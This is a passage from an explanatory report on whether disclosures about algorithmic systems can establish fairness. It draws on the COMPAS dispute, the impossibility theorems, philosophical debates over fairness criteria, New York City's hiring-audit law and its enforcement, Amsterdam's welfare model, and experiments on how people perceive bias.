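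### Fixed lists and open searches

The best argument for a fixed list is that it makes omissions visible. If every lender must report on the same 20 harms, a reader can compare lenders, follow one from year to year, and notice when one leaves a row blank. A lender that writes its own list can drop an awkward item without readers noticing. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index apparently lets companies do this with bias. Shelby and colleagues add that a shared vocabulary helps engineers and policy staff discuss the same harm at different levels of detail.

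However, people who work from a list tend to stop looking when they reach the end of it. Shelby and colleagues call this a paradox of their own work, which makes analysis more systematic but may "hinder practitioners' imagination". A lender can also answer a broad question about harm to society with a narrow test of how well customers understand its explanations.

Open searches can find biases that nobody thought to list, such as the preference for formal English that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, or the atlas's finding that agents phone on behalf of some groups and book online for others. Their results are harder to compare, since one company may report more biases than another only because it looked harder. A company that searches privately can also choose which findings to publish. Someone still sets the limits of an open search. The atlas covers only American activities,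 three attributes and choices between two actions, so it could not have found caste bias or a child wrongly taken into care.

A fixed list and an open search work better together. A regulator could require every lender to report on a fixed list and also to publish the method and results of an open search, including findings the lender considers trivial. The regulator could then add new kinds of harm to the list when searches or complaints reveal them, and keep the old entries so that results can be compared over time. Similarly, the AI Incident Database's editors created a category for material that did not fit instead of throwing it away.

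## Why disclosed facts do not settle whether a system is fair

The fifth assumption is that the reader has a standard for judging fairness. Suppose the lender's files are true, an expert has traced the gap in approvals to postcode, the figures come from real applicants, and the tables include every group that matters. The reader then knows how large the gap is and why it exists. To call it unfair, she also needs a premise that the files do not contain, about what the lender owes and to whom.

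A gap in approval rates breaks the first rule from the start of this report, equal approval rates for every group, but can satisfy the second, equal chances for people equally likely to repay. A rule against using anything that stands in for ethnicity would prohibit using postcode even when approval rates match. More loan data can show who repays, but not that repayment should be the criterion.

Some complaints about fairness do not compare groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that a system treats one person worse than another from the complaint that it treats her worse than it ought to, regardless of how it treats anyone else. Creditworthy borrowers whom a model refuses can make the second complaint even if the model makes this mistake equally often in every group.

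### Two readings of one table

The best-known dispute of this sort concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts in several US states use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It scores people from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire about matters such as past arrests, work, housing and drug use, but not race. Northpointe, the company that sold it, kept the formula secret.

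Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*, an article for the news organisation ProPublica, that the COMPAS program was biased against Black people. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes their method. The reporters used Florida's strong open-records laws to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the people assessed before trial, matched them to court records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

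| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

The reporters grouped defendants by whether they reoffended. Among those who did not, 45 per cent of Black people had received a higher score, compared with 23 per cent of White people. Among those who did, 28 per cent of Black people and 48 per cent of White people had received a low score. The program's mistakes therefore tended to count against Black defendants and in favour of White ones.

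Northpointe judged the scores by how often the people who received them reoffended. Among defendants with higher scores, 63 per cent of Black people and 59 per cent of White people reoffended, so a higher score was about equally reliable for both groups. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company analysed ProPublica's data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. Another group of researchers, Flores and colleagues, found that Black and White people with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend.

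ProPublica and Northpointe hardly disagreed about the facts. ProPublica had itself published the 63 and 59 per cent figures, next to the error rates. Disclosing the secret formula would not have helped either, because both sides were arguing about its results. Both could even appeal to the principle that like cases deserve like treatment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. ProPublica considered two defendants alike if they went on to behave in the same way, while Northpointe considered them alike if they had the same score.

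### Why the program could not pass both tests

It might seem that a better program would satisfy everyone. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short piece of algebra why this is usually impossible. It uses four quantities, each of which can be calculated separately for every group:

- The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- The *positive predictive value*, PPV, is the share of the people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe wanted this to be equal across groups.
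- The *false positive rate*, FPR, is the share of the people who do not reoffend whom the program flags anyway.
- The *false negative rate*, FNR, is the share of the people who reoffend whom the program fails to flag. ProPublica wanted both error rates to be equal across groups.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

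FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first term on the right differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but half of group A reoffends and a fifth of group B does.

| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
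| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags (60% of those who reoffend) | 300 | 120 |
| False flags (40% of all flags) | 200 | 80 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **40%** | **10%** |

People who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be falsely flagged in group A as in group B, although the program's flags are right equally often in both groups and it catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Closing this gap would create a gap in one of the other two measures. If the program lowered group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent and kept its flags 60 per cent reliable, it could catch only 75 of the group's 500 reoffenders. If it raised group B's rate to 40 per cent and still caught 120 of the group's 200 reoffenders, it would falsely flag 320 people, and only 27 per cent of its flags in that group would be right.

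Better prediction makes the conflict smaller. With a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10 and 2.5 per cent. But predictions of human behaviour are rarely that accurate, and those from COMPAS were much less accurate.

In the Florida data, the base rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for White defendants. With those base rates, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42 and 26 per cent for a program with the same PPV and FNR for both groups, at the average levels COMPAS achieved. The actual rates were 45 and 23 per cent, so most of the gap that ProPublica reported would have remained even if PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups.

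*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel theorem for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. The theorem concerns three conditions. The first is *calibration within groups*, which means that, for example, 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups.

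The reason these conflict takes only a few lines. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group must equal its base rate, p. Call the average score x for people who do not reoffend and y for people who do. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which means (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the last equation can hold for both only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that everyone who will reoffend gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the conditions can all approximately hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

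The theorem applies to scores from any source, including a judge's hunches and a computer's output. Publishing the code or collecting more data cannot remove the conflict unless it makes prediction nearly perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend which condition to give up.

The base rates can also be disputed. ProPublica, like Northpointe, could count only arrests, so unequal policing may explain part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent. If it does, a program could be well calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. Even if the figures are accurate, people disagree about whether it matters that past injustice helped produce them.

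### What a higher score leads to

The choice of standard depends partly on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives everyone flagged as high-risk the longest permitted penalty and everyone else the shortest. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties then equals the gap between their false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. If the penalties were 2 and 12 months, ProPublica's figures would mean that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants spent about two months longer in jail, on average, than White defendants.

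The same scores could instead be used to decide who gets help with housing or addiction. A false positive would then be someone who received help without needing it, and Black defendants would have little reason to object to a higher rate of false positives. The health tool that ranked patients by cost is an example of how accurate predictions can serve one purpose and fail another. Here the purpose also changes which kind of error a fair-minded person would worry about.

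Someone must also judge how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one crime, and no dataset contains the answer. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to flag someone who reoffends is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false flag. An official who accepts the higher figure will flag many more people than one who accepts the lower, even if both use the same scores.

### A fair prediction that fails ten tests

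Many scholars took the theorems to mean that some unfairness is inevitable. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, instead uses a thought experiment about people, coins and rooms to argue that most of the statistical tests are not requirements of fairness.

Each person is randomly given a coin and randomly assigned to room A or room B. The coins are weighted differently, and each has a label stating its true chance of landing heads. A program predicts whose coin will land heads. It uses the chance on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. No program could do better, and this one ignores the rooms, so it seems perfectly fair to the people in both.

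Suppose room A contains 12 people whose coins are labeled 0.75 and 8 whose coins are labeled 0.125, while room B contains 10 people with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads at their labeled rates, each room gets ten heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
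| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Hedden lists 11 proposed statistical criteria for fairness, and this program violates all of them except calibration within groups. The violations arise because the coins in room B are closer to even, which makes them harder to predict. They do not come from the conflict that the theorems describe, because the base rates are equal.

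One fair case that violates a condition is enough to show that the condition is not necessary for fairness, even if the case is unrealistic. Hedden acknowledges that a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong, such as a program using a proxy for race. The argument also covers only predictions, so a court could still use a fair prediction unfairly. In that case it may be better to change the bail policy, or the social conditions behind the base rates, than to change the program.

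### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that the label on a coin describes that coin alone. Anyone can find out a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing it many times, but a court can't release the same defendant many times to measure their chance of reoffending, so it has to look at what similar people did. Viganò and colleagues imagine a car insurer that can set a customer's price with either a model built only from her own driving record or one built from the records of many drivers, including some who resemble her in age or gender. An insurer that uses the second model charges her for what other drivers did, which Viganò and colleagues consider wrong unless something outweighs it.

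The benefits of predictions, such as the crimes they prevent, often outweigh the harm from mistakes. But Viganò and colleagues suggest that these benefits may justify the harm only if it falls proportionately on different groups, and that equal error rates might ensure this. If so, equal error rates could be a real requirement for predictions about people, even though they are irrelevant to predictions about coins.

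Hedden had partly anticipated this objection with a second version of the case. In it, a program makes accurate predictions of any kind about people, such as who will default on a loan, and those people are assigned at random to the two rooms. Most of the criteria can still fail, and it is hard to see how the program has wronged anyone for being in room B. But this version assumes that each score is the individual's true probability of defaulting, and the dispute is about whether anyone can know that from other people's records. Viganò and colleagues show that the coin case does not rule out equal error rates as a requirement of fairness, but not that fairness requires them. They say experts do not yet know which criterion it would require.

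Other critics question the use of random rooms to stand for race. Nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and being in that room does not affect how their coins land. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone object to models that predict worse for disadvantaged people than for advantaged ones when a better model is possible without placing an unreasonable burden on the advantaged. On this view, an accuracy gap that might be harmless between two rooms can be unjust between two races, because the model's users would be reinforcing an existing injustice.

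### Whether a calibrated score means the same for everyone

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden does not reject. It is usually valued because a score should mean the same thing for everyone who gets it. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70 per cent risk for White defendants but a 50 per cent risk for Black defendants, a judge who read it as 70 per cent for both groups would treat Black defendants too harshly.

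Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that a score can't have one meaning for a person who belongs to many groups. For example, in ProPublica's data, a higher score was about equally reliable for Black and White defendants, but among people rated high-risk, 47.5 per cent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men. A judge can take a Black woman's high-risk score at face value when considering her race, but should lower it when considering her sex. Considering her age, neighbourhood or work history may lead to yet another correction.

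A person's chance of doing something seems to depend on which group we place her in, and the statistics don't determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Hu adds that no imperfect program can be calibrated for every possible group, since one of those groups is exactly the people it got wrong. That group is artificial, and it seems reasonable to care only about groups that matter socially. But sex is plainly one of those, and choosing the rest requires an argument about which memberships matter morally.

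Fixing the problem for women can also break another rule that many people accept, that a program should ignore sex. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. In Hedden's pure case of this conflict, the coins have no labels, and we know only that those in room A land heads 10 per cent of the time and those in room B 30 per cent. The only way to give calibrated scores is then to use the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule that a program must ignore group membership. Someone who thinks the state should never sentence people by sex would keep it.

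Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to avoid choosing between calibration and equal error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the proposal as comparing only people from the two groups who match in every respect except the attribute in question. The matched groups should have similar base rates, which would remove the source of the conflict. But someone must first decide what to match, and that can be disputed. A lender that compares Black and White applicants with the same income treats income as separate from race, while critics hold that unequal income is part of what race is in America.

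According to Hu's summary of the philosophical literature, few of the proposed criteria might be necessary for fairness, and none is sufficient. If that is right, no set of published figures can prove that a system is fair. A large gap between groups can still be good evidence of a problem, and Hellman treats differences in the balance between false positives and false negatives as evidence of this kind.

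### When treating groups alike is the mistake

The standards so far all require something to be equal across groups, but sometimes the right answer differs between groups. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang et al., 2025) makes this point about language models. For example, US law requires men but not women to register for a military draft, so a model that gives both the same advice is wrong about one of them. Calling a group of Muslims terrorists is also more likely to reinforce a damaging stereotype than calling a group of girls terrorists.

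Wang and colleagues wrote about 16,000 questions to test whether models make distinctions when they should and avoid them when they should not. Their results from ten models suggested that ordinary bias tests don't measure this ability, and that common ways of reducing bias can weaken it. A developer could therefore publish an excellent score on a test that rewards identical treatment, and a reader who thinks some differences matter could reasonably count that score against the model.

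The philosopher Eva thinks that average scores should follow the groups' base rates, and that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of airport security, where every passenger's bag goes through the scanner even though some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying a weapon. Most people regard this as fair because it ignores the difference.

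### A law that requires a number but no verdict

Legislators can settle what counts as fair for practical purposes by writing a standard into law, but they do not always do so. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit that reports each group's impact ratio. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) note in *Local Law 144* that the law sets no threshold for fairness. Readers can apply the four-fifths rule from federal guidelines, but the city takes no action against a tool that fails it.

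In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), auditors at the company Eticas, write that they can calculate the impact ratio but cannot tell what the law is meant to achieve. The city may want groups to succeed at similar rates, or it may want each applicant to receive equal treatment regardless of existing inequalities. A tool could meet the first standard and fail the second, for example by selecting the same share of each group while judging applicants' qualifications badly. They think the city chose the impact ratio because it can be calculated without knowing who would have done the job well.

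Even the details of the calculation can change whether a system appears fair. For tools that give scores, the city's rules require comparing the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Filippi and colleagues show that two groups can be equal at the median and very unequal higher up if one group's scores are more spread out. They also checked for gender and ethnic disparities in ten models that a recruitment company had used to score more than 77,000 candidates, with a cut-off of 50 out of 100. In 4 of the 20 checks, the median and the company's cut-off gave results on different sides of the four-fifths line for at least one group. In three of those, a group fell below the line only when the company's cut-off was used.

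### The American dispute over unequal outcomes

US law has long recognized two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of an attribute such as race. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group much more than others, without a good enough business reason. The four-fifths rule concerns disparate impact.

In April 2025 President Trump signed executive order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". The order argues that such liability pushes employers to take race into account to even out their numbers, and that doing so is itself discrimination. Defenders of disparate-impact liability reply that an employer can exclude people through a proxy without intending to, and that unequal results are often the only visible sign.

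Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order cannot repeal a statute. But the order has changed what the government does. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds, and in 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the four-fifths guidelines.

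In their pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues found 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, although the models never received anyone's race. Readers can accept every figure in the study and still disagree about whether it shows discrimination. Someone who accepts disparate impact as discrimination would expect an employer to justify each of the 82 cases, but someone who accepts only disparate treatment may see no sign of discrimination, because the models applied one rule to everybody. The official interpretation of such figures also changed within about a year, although the facts about the software stayed the same.

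A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, uses another standard. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts models' answers. Bias here means a political slant, whereas in most of the research described above it means a difference in how a system treats groups of people.

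A developer might disclose that it trained its image generator to show doctors of every race. One reader would see this as a remedy for a stereotype, and another as the bias that the order prohibits. The order allows companies to show compliance partly by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions and test results, but officials who read them still need a view on what a neutral answer would be.

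### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system openly. In June 2025, *MIT Technology Review*, the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described how the city developed Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for officials to investigate for fraud or error. After the childcare benefits scandal, the city wanted to show that a government could use such a model responsibly. It chose a type of model that people can read, used 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or gender, tested for bias, consulted welfare recipients, and later let the journalists examine the model and its results.

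The city also decided in advance that the burden of wrongful investigations should fall evenly on different groups. The first version failed this standard because it wrongly flagged too many people from migrant backgrounds. The developers changed how much weight different cases had in training, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged too many Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than the city's own caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look, and the city dropped it.

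Amsterdam could judge the model by the standard it had chosen, and openness helped it do so. But the Participation Council, which represents people on welfare, opposed using such a model on welfare applicants at all, however evenly the errors fell. Officials who supported the project hoped it would make investigations fairer and less frequent. Both sides had a great deal of information about the model, but they disagreed about whether a city may treat people who ask for help as possible cheats. The council's objection was non-comparative, so a smaller gap between groups would not have answered it.

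### What open disagreement is worth

A defender of disclosure can argue that these disputes count in its favour. Every risk score contains a choice between kinds of error. Before 2016 Northpointe had made that choice for Broward County's defendants, and few people outside the company knew there was a choice to make. ProPublica obtained the scores, published its data and provoked an argument. Chouldechova then used the same data to show that the score could not satisfy both sides, because one wanted equal error rates and the other equal reliability. Legislators and judges can now ask for either, knowing that they give up the other.

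This is a real gain, even though it doesn't provide the verdict on fairness that disclosure was supposed to deliver. It also depends on publishing the right measures, because a developer that reports only the one on which its system does well hides the choice again while appearing open. Developers could avoid this by publishing all the error rates and explaining their priorities, as Mitchell and colleagues advise, and by adding the predictive values. Committing to a standard before seeing the results, as Amsterdam did, also makes it harder to choose a standard just because the system passes it.

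Better understanding may not bring more agreement about fairness. Datta and colleagues count more than 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and cite research in which non-experts had trouble understanding them. Those who best understood the rule that groups should succeed at equal rates tended to like it less. Datta and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more attention to what the public understands and accepts, because choosing any of these definitions has consequences for other people.

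Some improvements don't require choosing between standards of fairness. If a lender can make fewer mistakes about one group without making more about anyone else, the change is justified under nearly every standard discussed here. An error in the code that halves some applicants' recorded wages is wrong by any standard. Published results can reveal such improvements, and people who disagree about what fairness requires can still agree to make them.

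## Who reads disclosures, and what changes as a result

Even if the reader of the lender's files has accurate figures, understands them, and has a standard by which the approval gap is unfair, the refused applicants are no better off until someone makes the lender change. The sixth assumption is that someone reads the record, judges it and can act on it. New York City has tried this with employers through its law on bias audits of hiring software.

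### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires an independent auditor to conduct the yearly audit of tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law does not require figures on age or disability.

The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. An applicant may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer generally doesn't have to provide one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation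 and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The rules specify the arithmetic, but Cen and Alur point out that the auditor decides how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. According to the city's guidance (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), the city does not approve auditors and has set no standard for statistical significance. If there are too few real applicants, the auditor may use test data, and the city has no requirements for that data.

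The guidance also lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same vendor's tool, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. An employer may rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. Suppose other employers supply 10,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool selects half of each. A bank adds 100 applicants from each group, and the tool selects 30 from one and 60 from the other. The bank's own impact ratio is 0.50, but the pooled ratio on its website is 0.99. An applicant would learn almost nothing about the bank from the pooled ratio. At pymetrics, the overall figures similarly hid large gaps in individual positions.

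### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, and interviews and experience 30 per cent each, has to commission an audit. If it gave the score and the interview equal weight, it could use the same software without an audit, as long as the score never overruled other conclusions.

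Each employer makes this judgement about itself, and outsiders can't see how it weighs its criteria. Wright and colleagues studied the result in *Null Compliance* (2024) by having 155 Cornell students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or ran popular internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each one, checking its website and its pages on two job sites.

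| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found no published audit for about 95 per cent of employers, but researchers cannot tell how many of these employers broke the law. Some may have no such tool, or may have decided that their tool falls outside the definition. Others may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some may have posted the audit where the students didn't find it, or commissioned one and not published it. Employers may also send notices by post or email, which the students would not have received because they did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty *null compliance*.

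Of the 26 employers that answered the team's emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside the companies could check. One said it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. The law may have caused that change, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software treat applicants more fairly.

Even motivated readers had trouble finding the documents. The students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in searches that often failed. Fewer than a third of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. None of the published audits explained the figures well enough for a job seeker to decide whether to apply. An applicant who understood the figures would still have no data on how fairly the employer's human recruiters behave.

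### What the published audits contain

In a later, much larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one position or set of positions. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. In 62 per cent of the audits, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

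Most of the reports used data on real applicants, but about one in six used test data. Some of the test data consisted of computer-generated random scores, which don't show how the tool scores people. Reports from four companies that used HireVue's tools, including JetBlue and Pfizer, seemed to contain results from the same analyses. This is plausible under the pooling rule, but a reader comparing the four companies could mistake one set of results for several.

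In the Cornell study, only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were holding back bad results, and auditors had told a related research team that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. Both findings can be true because one audit contains many ratios. But many employers in the second study did publish a result that could attract a lawsuit, so selective publication cannot fully explain why the Cornell study found so few low ratios.

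Missing data makes even the good ratios uncertain. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues suppose that all x applicants with missing data belong to one group. If the tool assessed n known members of that group and selected s of them, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x)

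In an imaginary audit in the city's rules, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 White applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. These are extreme cases, and the true ratio is probably much closer to 0.84. Across the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 on the extreme assumption, and 28 per cent could if the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones.

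The rules also allow auditors to leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This is statistically reasonable, because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. But the groups they leave out are mostly Indigenous, so a reader from one of them often finds no figure for her group.

### How the city checked

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. The low number is unsurprising, since people are unlikely to complain about software they do not know exists.

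People who did try to complain might not have succeeded. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75 per cent never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one caller to send the complaint to the employer she was complaining about. (They work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits under this law.)

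The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where the companies posted the results. These violations are unproven, and several could belong to one company. The 32 companies were also the easy ones to check, because researchers had already found their published audits, and neither count covers employers that published nothing.

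The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. With so few complaints and so many lost calls, it would have seen little evidence even if non-compliance were widespread. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that nobody reports, or to investigate all 17 potential violations.

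The department became more assertive in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes the department's larger budget, additional staff and new research division, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. Better enforcement could produce more audits and make them more accurate, but it would not by itself make a tool fairer, because the law doesn't require tools to achieve any particular audit result.

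### What people notice in training data

Applicants in New York rarely read the audits. In experiments, researchers can show people the information directly and test how they interpret it.

In *Racial bias in AI training data* (2025), Cheng Chen, S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues showed people samples of the photographs used to train a system that recognises facial expressions. In some versions, nearly all the happy faces were White and nearly all the sad ones Black. In others, one race was missing. Across three experiments with 769 participants, most people noticed no racial bias. Black participants were more likely than White participants to see it, mainly when Black people were over-represented among the unhappy faces. People became more suspicious when they saw the finished system make more mistakes on faces of one race.

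This test was easy in some respects, because the participants had a small set of pictures with a visible pattern, while a person reading a summary of billions of documents has far less evidence. However, the participants were not experts and had not been asked to audit the system, so the result does not show that a trained reader would miss the same pattern. The result suggests that a developer cannot rely on the public to find problems in its data, and that error rates by group are more useful to most people than samples of the data.

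### Whether explanations help people detect unfairness

Explanations can expose unfairness when they directly show the unfair factor. In *Explaining Models* (2019), Dodge and colleagues showed 160 online workers predictions of reoffending based on the COMPAS data, with one of four kinds of explanation. People rated a prediction as less fair when told that it would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Explanations of the model as a whole were less useful for spotting such cases, and some kinds of explanation made people more confident that the system was fair.

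The lender's model never receives ethnicity, so its explanations would mention only postcode. Goyal and colleagues studied this harder case in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Participants predicted loan outcomes with help from a model whose bias came either from gender itself or from a proxy for it, the applicant's university. Explanations helped participants notice the direct bias but not the indirect one, and in both cases tended to make them agree more with the model's biased predictions. Telling participants that the model was biased and that university was related to gender helped them recognise the indirect bias and make fairer decisions.

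Readers who notice a suspicious factor may still not know when the model is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had people guess occupations from short biographies with a model's help. When the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, people overrode more of the model's stereotyped recommendations. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they followed the model more, including when it made stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones.

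Readers' own interests also affect how they judge an algorithm. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and that this effect was stronger than the effect of telling them the algorithm was heavily biased against particular groups. An applicant who gets a loan is therefore a poor check on the lender, even if she reads all its disclosures.

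These experiments were mostly short online tasks with nothing at stake for the participants, and a loan officer or a refused borrower might read more carefully. Still, the results consistently show that an explanation can change how fair a decision seems without making people better at judging it.

### Companies that improved after researchers named them

The best evidence that disclosure can change a product comes from a small group of expert readers. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, repeated the *Gender Shades* test to measure what changed after the first study named three companies. The original researchers had sent the companies the results before publication, giving them time to respond. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini used the same photographs to retest the three companies' products and to test those of Amazon and Kairos.

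| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon (not named) | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos (not named) | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points, and overall error rates also fell, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making more errors on other groups.

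The timing and the contrast with Amazon and Kairos make it likely that the publicity had some effect, but the study's design can't separate that effect from ordinary progress. The named companies weren't chosen at random, and nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so those two may have been improving just as fast from a worse start. The named companies also knew which kind of photographs the researchers used, and may have improved more on those than on the pictures customers submit. The study measured errors on a test, so it can't show whether the publicity reduced the harm anyone suffered. Some critics don't want software to guess gender from faces at all, however accurately, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature.

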